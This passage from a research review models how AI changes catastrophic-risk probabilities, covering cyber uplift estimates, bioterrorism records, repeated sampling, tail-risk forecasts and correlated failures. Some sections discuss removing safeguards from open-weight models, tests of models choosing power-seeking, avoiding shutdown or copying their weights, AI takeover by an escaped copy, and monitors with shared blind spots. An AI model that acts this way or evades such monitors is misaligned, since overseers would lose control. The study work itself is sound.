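Multiplying the four factors gives the expected annual loss. The researchers first estimated each one for attackers who get little or no benefit from AI, using past incidents and reports from governments and security companies. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve progressively harder problems from two hacking benchmarks.

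Nine human cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed the estimates with the others, then gave a second set. This was a lot of work because each person had to make 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, prompting the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

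The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer repeatedly picked an expert, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. The results formed a distribution of possible losses.

The paper defines volume uplift as the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, where the number of attacks is actors multiplied by attempts per actor. It also calculates how much each factor contributes to the total increase. Because the factors multiply, it compares the logarithms of their increases. Here is how this works with made-up numbers:

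| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times | 41% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times | 18% |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times | 41% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | none | 0% |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7 times | 100% |

Volume uplift in this example is 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8.

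The best AI systems of the time increased the modeled expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Volume uplift was largest for phishing and data breaches. No single factor dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver. The simulated experts explained that making more attempts is more likely to attract the police, and that attackers may lack the infrastructure for extra attacks.

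This is some evidence against the idea that AI will mainly let each criminal attack far more often. But most of it comes from simulated experts, whose estimates differed most from those of human experts on this kind of question. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower.

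The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, especially when they considered more capable AI. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Disagreement about quantities can greatly change the calculated probability of at least one success. If two people agree that p is one in 1,000, but one expects 100 attempts and the other 10,000, the first will calculate a probability of about 10% and the second almost 100%.

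Forecasters partly choose what counts as an attempt. One criminal campaign may send thousands of phishing emails. In one scenario, SaferAI's researchers start counting an attack when a recipient clicks, and treat the preparation for the campaign as certain to succeed. Failed preparation therefore reduces the number of attempts instead of the probability of success. Forecasters can account for these failures either way, but one who takes the number of attempts from one source and the probability of success from another could easily leave out a step or count it twice.

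The models measure annual economic loss, not the probability of a catastrophe. Thousands of small thefts can produce a larger expected loss than a rare attack that would cripple a country. The researchers acknowledge that experts struggle to account for extreme events when estimating an average, and that such events would need separate modelling. They also leave out improvements in defence, and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

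*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same multiplication to biological attacks, but develops only the probability of success and gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm from each. It improves on the simple chain by recognizing that an attacker may have several ways to complete a step. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working and the attacker can try them all, the step has a 66% chance of success. A model that includes only one route will make the attack look too difficult. The paper also notes that some steps involve physical barriers, which AI affects less.

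### Why capable people may not become attackers

Multiplying the number of capable people by the share of people with destructive motives is valid only if skill and motive are unrelated. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. AI could change this by giving people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make one.

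Suppose a million people have the skill to make some weapon, and one person in 100,000 in the general population would use it. If skill and motive were unrelated, about ten people would have both. If skilled people were a hundred times less likely than others to have the motive, the expected number would be 0.1.

Now suppose that AI gives the skill to 100 million people with ordinary motives. About 1,000 of them would be willing to use the weapon. The number of capable people would rise a hundredfold, but the number who are both capable and willing would rise ten-thousandfold. The small overlap between the two groups helps explain why the risk has been low so far, but it is also a reason to expect the risk to rise quickly if AI does spread the skill.

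It is less clear how much AI spreads the ability to carry out an attack. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that ESM3, an AI model used in biology, could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier. The paper cites Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who found that if attackers' capabilities follow a power law, with many weak actors and a few very strong ones, making several steps easier is like reducing the number of steps. Having fewer steps would put success within reach of more of the weak actors. But the judgement about the four steps is subjective, and making a step easier does not mean that a beginner can complete it.

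Newly enabled attackers may also be much less able than existing ones. Suppose ten experienced groups each make one attempt a year with a 5% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.5. AI then enables 1,000 amateurs to make one attempt each, with a one in 10,000 chance of success. They raise the expected number by 0.1, to 0.6. Assuming that all 1,010 attackers had a 5% chance would raise it to about 50. In this example, AI would add more risk by doubling the experienced groups' chances than by enabling all 1,000 amateurs.

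SaferAI found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. It also examined whether AI enables criminals to attack larger and better-defended targets. In its ransomware models, AI increased the number of actors attacking small companies but made little difference to the number attacking large ones. The results for power stations and other infrastructure were mixed.

Finally, someone who wants to attack may not want a catastrophe. A ransomware gang needs its victims to survive and pay, and a terrorist group may want publicity or concessions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) therefore separates the rate of attempts, their success rate and their severity when it considers how wars that aren't between great powers could affect catastrophic terrorism. Based on analysts' judgement rather than measurement, it rates an increase in the success rate as highly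 likely as AI capabilities spread, but an increase in severity as only a "realistic possibility".

### Past chemical and biological attacks

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a database of 565 events between 1990 and 2020. The database covers ideologically motivated attacks, plots and threats by people and groups acting independently of a state, but not purely criminal cases.

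| Type of event | Events | Deaths | Deaths per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 2.2 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 0.15 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(Some events involved more than one type, so the rows add up to more than 565.)

The 123 biological events average about four a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, or about one a year. Only one of the 42, the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, killed anyone. The totals depend on what researchers include, and neither is a count of attempts at catastrophe. Tin and colleagues describe bioterrorism as chiefly a way to disrupt society and make people feel vulnerable.

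None of the 123 biological events was a catastrophe, but this alone doesn't establish that p is tiny. If all of them had been independent attempts at catastrophe, each with a 2.4% chance of success, there would still have been a 5% chance that they all failed. If only ten were real attempts, the same would be true with a 26% chance of success each. The death tolls are better evidence that p is tiny, because most of these events killed nobody and so were not near misses that slightly better luck for the attackers would have turned into mass death.

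Human attackers also make few attempts compared with the number of times people run an AI model. At four attempts a year, p would have to be about 1.7% for the chance of at least one success within ten years to reach 50%. If AI increased the rate to 40 a year, p would still have to be about one in 580. The argument from repetition therefore needs either a fairly high chance of success per attempt or an enormous increase in attempts. If p were one in a million, a success within ten years would remain very unlikely even at 40 attempts a year.

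The number of attempts can also fall. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found that recorded incidents rose to 32 in 2016, then declined to three to five a year by 2020–2021. Knowledge of chemistry did not become scarcer in those years, so something else must have driven the decline. Half of the incidents since 1970 took place in South Asia or the Middle East and North Africa, which suggests that local conflicts may matter more than access to technical knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with models in which the number of attackers simply grows as technology becomes cheaper.

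### How access to models affects the number of attackers

An AI system can help only the attackers who can use it. Companies run closed models on their own computers, so they can refuse dangerous requests, monitor customers and close accounts. But determined users have repeatedly found ways past these safeguards, so SaferAI assumes in its risk models that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. It suggests that future versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets this access.

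For open-weight models, that probability is much closer to one. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware, owned or rented, can run the models and try to remove the safeguards. The developers cannot monitor these copies or take them back. If an open-weight model had a capability that another company offered only to a few trusted customers, anyone able to run the model could use it.

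Open-weight models are not far behind the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, earlier measured an average lag of three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI found a gap of eight points on its index of general capability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in hacking is longer, at six to seven months, according to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

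If this continues, keeping a model closed will delay wider access to its capabilities by months. If attackers would otherwise try at a steady rate, a six-month delay reduces the number of attempts over ten years by only 5%. The delay helps more if defenders use it to reduce p, for example by finding and fixing the flaws that the new model can exploit.

However, repairs help only once people install them. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a repair before it reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to find the original flaw. In another October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 per release. Almost any attacker could afford that, though Epoch's researchers may have needed skills that an amateur would lack.

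## What happens when the chance per attempt is unequal or unknown

Attempts differ in their chances of success, and nobody knows those chances precisely. People often deal with both problems by putting an average p into the basic formula. The result is too low when the chances differ between attempts, though usually only slightly, and too high when all attempts share one unknown chance, sometimes by a very large amount.

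### Attempts with different chances of success

Suppose one attempt has a 50% chance of success and another, independent attempt has a 10% chance. Both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, so the chance of at least one success is 55%. If each attempt instead had the average chance of 30%, the chance of at least one success would be 51%.

The same holds for any number of independent attempts. If their chances of success are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, all of them fail with probability

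(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

According to the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of n non-negative numbers is never more than their average raised to the power n. Here the average of the numbers is 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average chance of success. The probability that all the attempts fail is therefore at most (1 − p̄)^n, and the probability of at least one success is at least

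1 − (1 − p̄)^n

If two numbers have average m and each differs from it by d, their product is (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d², which is largest when d is zero, meaning the numbers are equal.

The correction is small when every attempt is unlikely to succeed. In the earlier example of ten experienced groups with a 5% chance each and 1,000 amateurs with a one in 10,000 chance each, the probability of at least one success is 45.8%. It would be 45.1% if all 1,010 attackers had the average chance. The correction is large only if a few attempts are very likely to succeed. With one expected success, the probability of at least one is about 63% if the chance is spread evenly over 1,000 attempts, but 100% if one attempt is certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail.

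If attackers' chances of success differ but are known, using the average introduces little error. The average is hard to estimate, though, because it may depend mostly on a few very capable attackers.

### One chance of success that nobody knows

Now suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, but nobody knows what it is. It might depend on the difficulty of a laboratory step that no amateur has ever tried. A forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or zero. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%, and if p is zero, every attempt will fail. The forecaster should therefore average 87% and zero, which gives about 43%. More attempts can't raise this above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that p is zero. Putting the average p of 1% into the formula would give 63%, which is too high.

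Jensen's inequality shows that this happens whatever the forecaster believes about p. Plotted against p, the curve (1 − p)^n bends upwards, so it never falls below a straight line that touches it at one point. If that point is the average, p̄, then

(1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − p̄)^n − n(1 − p̄)^(n−1) × (p − p̄)

Averaging both sides over the possible values of p removes the last term, because the average of p − p̄ is zero. The probability that all attempts fail is therefore at least (1 − p̄)^n, so the probability of at least one success is at most 1 − (1 − p̄)^n.

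The gap can be enormous. Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown probability with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the mean is 1%. The probability that all n attempts fail is then

Γ(b + n) × Γ(a + b) / [Γ(b) × Γ(a + b + n)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

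| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p is known to be 1% | Chance if p is unknown with this distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 69% |

About 52% of the belief in this distribution is on values of p below one in 10,000, including a third on values below one in a million. Even at one in 10,000, 1,000 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a success. The mean is as high as 1% only because 18% of the belief is on values above 1%.

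A forecaster with better evidence about p would get a much higher probability. If a is 10 and b is 990, the mean is still 1%, but the distribution is concentrated close to it, so 1,000 attempts give a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

The expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts is ten in all these cases, because it depends only on the mean. Someone planning for survivable attacks can therefore use the average p, but for an irreversible catastrophe, the spread of beliefs about p also matters.

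Uncertainty about p lowers the chance of at least one success compared with using the average p, but usually raises it compared with using a best guess. In the example with a mean of 1%, the median is about one in 16,000. Using the median as p would give a 6% chance of success in 1,000 attempts, when the correct figure is 37%.

This affects how to combine the views of experts who disagree about p. The right procedure is to run the calculation for each value of p and then average the results. Suppose one expert puts p at one in 100, another puts it at one in a million, and we trust them equally. For 1,000 attempts, the first expert's figure gives almost 100% and the second's gives 0.1%, so the combined answer is about 50%. Averaging their values of p first would give 99%, and using a compromise of one in 10,000 would give 10%. The nested formula for AI takeover followed the right procedure,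 with some probability assigned to p being exactly zero.

### Evidence from language models that try many times

Nobody can measure how the chance of a catastrophe grows with the number of attempts, but researchers can give a language model the same problem thousands of times. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues did this with mathematics and programming problems in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. The last column of this table shows what the basic formula would predict if every problem had the same p.

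| Model and type of problem | Solved with one try | Solved with many tries | Prediction from one average p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) | over 99.99% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) | over 99.99% |

Repetition helped a great deal, but much less than it would have if every problem had the average p. The problems differ in difficulty, and each keeps its own p through all the tries, so someone who picks a problem at random is in the same position as the forecaster who doesn't know p. For many problems, p is close to zero. None of the eight Pythia models solved any programming-contest problem, even with 10,000 tries at each.

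Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the shape of these curves in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For any one problem, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries, as the basic formula predicts. Averaged over the problems, it usually falls only as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of tries and b is a constant. They confirmed the exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests to systems including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. They also proved that the average follows a power law if the number of problems whose chance of success per try is near zero follows one too, and, under mild conditions, only if it does. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the "if" part.

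For a beta distribution, the constant b in the power law equals the parameter a. In the example with a = 0.1, making ten times as many attempts therefore cuts the chance that they all fail by only about a fifth. Repetition can help more on real problems. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted beta distributions to the curves from *Large Language Monkeys* and found typical exponents of about 0.35, at which ten times as many attempts would cut that chance by about 55%.

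Levi could also fit the curves by assuming that each new try is less independent of the earlier ones. Both explanations fit the average curve. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that repeated tries at the same problem behaved as independent ones would, which supports the first explanation, that the chance of success varies between problems.

The slow rise depends on some problems being almost hopeless. Llama 3 8B Instruct eventually complied with all of the harmful requests, and its average chance of refusing every time fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. For catastrophe, the corresponding question is how likely it is that some step is practically impossible, and we cannot estimate that from curves for mathematics problems.

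Even when part of a curve has been measured, the rest is hard to predict. Researchers used to plot success against the number of tries on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the early part of a curve may not have the same slope as the later part. The easier problems can dominate at first, so the failure rate seems to fall quickly, and the hardest problems dominate only after many more tries. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem, which gave more accurate predictions. Their method assumes that the chance of success per try stays fixed for each problem, so it doesn't apply to someone who changes approach after each failure.

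Repeated tries are also less useful if nobody can tell which one worked. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 tries per problem and 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues used standard automatic methods to pick a final answer, the share of correct picks rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. An attacker who asks a model for instructions many times has a similar problem, and may have to test each set in the real world, which uses resources and risks getting caught. The last step of a takeover attempt doesn't have this problem, because success would be obvious.

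### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

When a company releases a model, users send it different queries, so the chance of causing a catastrophe varies from query to query. The company doesn't know the average chance, because a few unusual queries may account for nearly all of the risk, and a small test may well miss them.

Jones and colleagues tried to predict such risks from small tests. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 even if the model refuses it every time in a short test. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour:

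1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that all the terms 1 − pᵢ are multiplied together, as in the formula for unequal attempts.

Their forecasting method has three steps. They estimate the elicitation probability of every query in the test. They then take the ten highest and see how quickly the probability rises as queries become rarer. Finally, they extend this trend to queries too rare to appear in the test. In the pattern they found, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time queries become ten times rarer. With invented numbers, and a factor of three quarters, it would look like this:

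| Rank of the query | Logarithm of its elicitation probability | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | −12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −5.06 | 1 in 160 |

Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all combinations of test size and release size, forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Their average error was a factor of about 50, so some of them must have been very far off. For the aggregate risk, the average error was a factor of about 20. The method underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

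They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy its own weights elsewhere. They asked it multiple-choice questions under about 100,000 sets of background instructions, each giving it a role such as a medical or sales assistant. Some roles made it much more likely to pick the misaligned option, which is direct evidence that the chance of a misaligned choice can vary between copies of one model. The forecasts of the highest probability of picking it were off by only 0.05 on average. But a model that picks an option in a made-up question may not do the same thing with real tools.

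The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, but a popular model receives far more than that. The researchers assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test and that users would not adapt to refusals. For most of the misuse forecasts, they measured the probability of one particular sentence, because estimating the probability of any useful instructions requires many sampled answers.

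Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address this last problem in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To measure how much repetition matters, they first gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and compared each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 answers drawn at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
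|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B with one answer per request, but much safer with 10,000 answers. All five models are open-weight, so someone could ask a private copy the same question thousands of times without anyone noticing.

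Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from it, and then corrected for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth. The results matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

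They also found that an innocent change of wording can alter the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of 25 rewordings. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the others. But after measuring 30% of the reworded requests, they could predict fairly well how likely it was that any of the rest exceeded a given level of risk.

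This makes the method of Jones and colleagues more realistic, because it can start from the probability of any harmful answer instead of one chosen sentence. It still requires another AI to judge which answers are harmful and access to the model's weights. The models tested were fairly small and answered one question at a time. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for an agent that takes hundreds of actions over several hours.

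### What a clean record proves

For about 82% of the requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The chance of a harmful answer to these requests could be zero or just too small to have shown up.

If an event has the same probability p in each of N independent trials and never happens, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/N. This is because the chance of never seeing the event is about e^(−Np), which equals 5% when Np = −ln(0.05), or about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tries without the event, the bound is about three in 10,000. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, −ln(α)/N for a confidence level of 1 − α, so a 99% bound is about 4.6/N.

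The bound means that if p were higher than 3/N, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely. It does not mean that p is 95% likely to be lower, since that probability also depends on what we believed about p beforehand. p is not likely to be close to the bound, either. Doctors face the same difficulty with complications they have not yet seen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with warning in 1983 that observing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

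A test of 100,000 clean runs shows that p is probably no more than three in 100,000, but we can infer very little from it about what will happen in a billion runs.

| True chance per run | Chance that 100,000 test runs are all clean | Expected events in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 billion | over 99.99% | 0.1 |

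The test would usually come back clean in each of the last three rows, even though the expected number of events ranges from 1,000 to 0.1. A developer would need about 300 billion clean runs to show with 95% confidence that a billion runs have less than a 1% chance of producing even one event.

After 100,000 clean test runs, the forecast for a billion runs therefore depends mostly on prior beliefs. Someone who started with the beta distribution from earlier (a = 0.1 and b = 9.9) would put the chance of at least one event at 60%. Someone who started by treating every value of p as equally likely would put it at 99.99%. Someone who started out 90% sure that the event was impossible would put it at 10% or less.

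A developer can learn more by testing the steps of a conjunctive chain separately. Suppose an attempt must complete three steps, and each step fails in all of its 3,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the chance of success is about one in 1,000 for each step, so the bound for the whole chain is about one in a billion. Reaching that bound takes 9,000 trials instead of three billion, although the chance that all three bounds hold could be as low as 85%. The trials of each step must start from a situation in which the earlier steps have succeeded, because the probabilities in a chain are conditional.

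The rule of three also requires the developer to decide in advance what to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) deal with failures that nobody has thought of. They ask how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure not seen in any earlier one. This resembles the old problem in ecology of estimating the chance that the next animal recorded will belong to a new species.

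A developer who keeps testing and stops after a long stretch without a new kind of failure may have been lucky. To allow for this, the method works like a series of bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still above some limit, such as 10%. Each session without a new kind of failure increases the developer's stake a little, and each new kind reduces it. As long as the claim is true, the odds do not favour the developer, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The developer can check after every session and stop once the stake has grown that much.

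Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, which they sorted into 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. No more than about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure, so the testing only had to roughly halve that chance. New kinds kept turning up because many were rare. Using a cheaper AI judge reduced the sessions needing a reliable check to 896, but raised the total to 8,943.

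A 10% limit may be adequate for coding mistakes that a user can undo, but it is far too high for failures that could contribute to a catastrophe. Establishing a much lower limit would take many more sessions. The guarantee also holds only if the developer draws the test tasks from the same mixture that users will bring, or knows exactly how the two mixtures differ.

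## Shared causes that make attempts succeed or fail together

Most of the calculations so far treat attempts as independent once we know their chances of success. But real attempts often depend on the same thing. Two attackers may both rely on a flaw in the same program, and all copies of a model have the same weights. These shared causes make attempts correlated, meaning that they succeed or fail together more often than independent attempts would.

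### One success or many

If 100 attempts each have a 1% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and the chance that ten or more succeed is about one in 13 million. If the attempts are perfectly correlated, all 100 succeed or all 100 fail, so both chances are 1%. The expected number of successes is one in either case.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose all 100 attempts face the same defence, which might have a flaw that lets them all through. Each attempt also has some chance of succeeding independently of the others. In the table, each attempt's total chance of success stays at 1%, but the portion that comes from the shared flaw varies.

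| Share of the 1% that comes from the flaw | Chance of at least one success | Chance of ten or more successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
| A tenth | 60% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 40% | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1% | 1 in 100 |

When a tenth of the chance of success comes from the flaw, the probability of at least one success barely changes, but the probability of ten or more rises about 13,000-fold. Someone who had seen only isolated successes could hardly tell that the flaw was there.

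Partial correlation can make a large number of successes more likely than perfect correlation does. Suppose the 100 attempts come from ten different models, ten attempts each, and that a model's attempts all succeed or all fail, independently of the other models. The chance of ten or more successes is then 9.6%, compared with 1% when all 100 attempts succeed or fail together. No pattern of correlation could raise this chance above 10%, because the expected number of successes would then be more than one, and here it is exactly one.

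Whether correlation makes a catastrophe more or less likely therefore depends on how many successful attempts the catastrophe requires. If one is enough, as with a pathogen that spreads around the world, correlation lowers the risk, for the same mathematical reason that uncertainty about a shared p does. If it takes many successes close together, correlation can greatly raise the risk. For example, a country could probably cope with hackers shutting down one power station, but perhaps not thirty on the same day.

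An AI takeover could require one success or a great many. A single escaped copy that went on to seize power would need only one. The scenario that Barak doubts, in which AI systems throughout the world's infrastructure turn malicious at once, would need a great many.

All of this holds p fixed, but correlation between safeguards can raise p. Suppose an attempt has to get past three monitors that each miss 10% of attempts. If the monitors fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, compared with one in ten if they have identical blind spots.

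### What attempts have in common

Copies of one model are the most obvious case, because they differ only in their inputs and in the random choices the software makes when it generates an answer. An input that makes one copy behave dangerously will probably do the same to any other. Thousands of copies that read the same news story or software notice could therefore start behaving dangerously on the same day, even after months without problems.

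Models from different companies have different weights, but their developers train them on overlapping data and in similar ways. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, suggest this could make capable models alike, either because they learn to pick out the same patterns in the data or because training them to give answers that people prefer might push them all towards the same kind of answer. The researchers did not test either explanation.

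Attempts can also share tools and suppliers, and this applies to human attackers too, even if they have little else in common. Suppose 1,000 amateurs ask the same AI model how to make a weapon. The instructions have a 10% chance of working, and if they work, each amateur has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 10%. If each had relied on a different source with the same odds, it would be 63%. Using the same model makes it more likely that all of them fail, but if the instructions work, about ten will succeed.

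Attackers who don't know of one another may have the same target. If many organisations use a program with a serious flaw, every attacker who knows of the flaw has a good chance of succeeding against any of them. Once an organisation installs a fix, none of those attackers can use the flaw against it.

### Common-cause failures in engineering

Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because the backups that protect dangerous machinery may all fail for the same reason. Two pumps that cool a reactor may depend on the same power supply, or the same technician may have serviced both badly.

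Karl Fleming, an engineer in the nuclear industry, introduced a simple way to allow for this in the 1970s, the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect only that component and those whose cause disables all the backups as well. The share of failures in the latter group is called beta (β). If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is about

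βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose Q is 1% and β is 10%.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

A third pump would make failure a hundred times less likely if the pumps failed independently, but with the common cause it lowers the risk by only about 7%. The engineers would do better to give the two existing pumps separate power supplies. The earlier table of 100 attempts uses the same model, with successful attacks in place of broken pumps.

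The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component. Later versions, such as the alpha-factor model, also allow for causes that disable only some of them. Engineers estimate the parameters of these models from records of past failures. Nobody has such records for AI takeover, so a forecaster can use the models to see how much a shared cause might matter but not to calculate the actual risk.

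Two pumps that share a power supply have an obvious common cause of failure. Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes by having separate teams write the same program. They expected independent teams to make different mistakes, so that a majority vote among the programs would nearly always be right.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence system. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the programs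 failed independently. In the worst cases, eight of the 27 failed at once.

The students had not copied one another. Some test cases were harder to handle correctly, and different students made mistakes on the same ones. The experiment showed that having people work separately isn't enough to make their failures independent. It involved only one program, written by students, so we can't use it to estimate how strong the effect is elsewhere. A vote among several versions may still be better than relying on one.

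### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Like those student programs, AI models from different companies are built by different people to do similar things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

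One difficulty with such comparisons is that accurate models often agree just because they are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, introduced a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model grading other models' answers tends to favour models similar to itself. This is a problem for developers who use one AI to check another, because a checker with the same blind spots will miss some of the most important mistakes.

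Ross and colleagues compared models' behaviour instead of their test answers. They gave seven models 64 situations in a financial market and recorded how much each model chose to buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision that was a sensible response to the gap between an asset's price and its real value, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs of more capable models. Coming from the same company made no significant difference, but 21 pairs drawn from seven models are too few to rule out such an effect, and Kim and colleagues did find one.

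If the remaining behaviour were independent, it would cancel out across a large enough group of traders. Ross and colleagues show why it doesn't. Let σ² be the variance of one model's remaining behaviour and ρ the average correlation between models. The variance of the average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In their data, one model had a variance of 0.021, and even an unlimited number of different models would lower it only to 0.010, about half.

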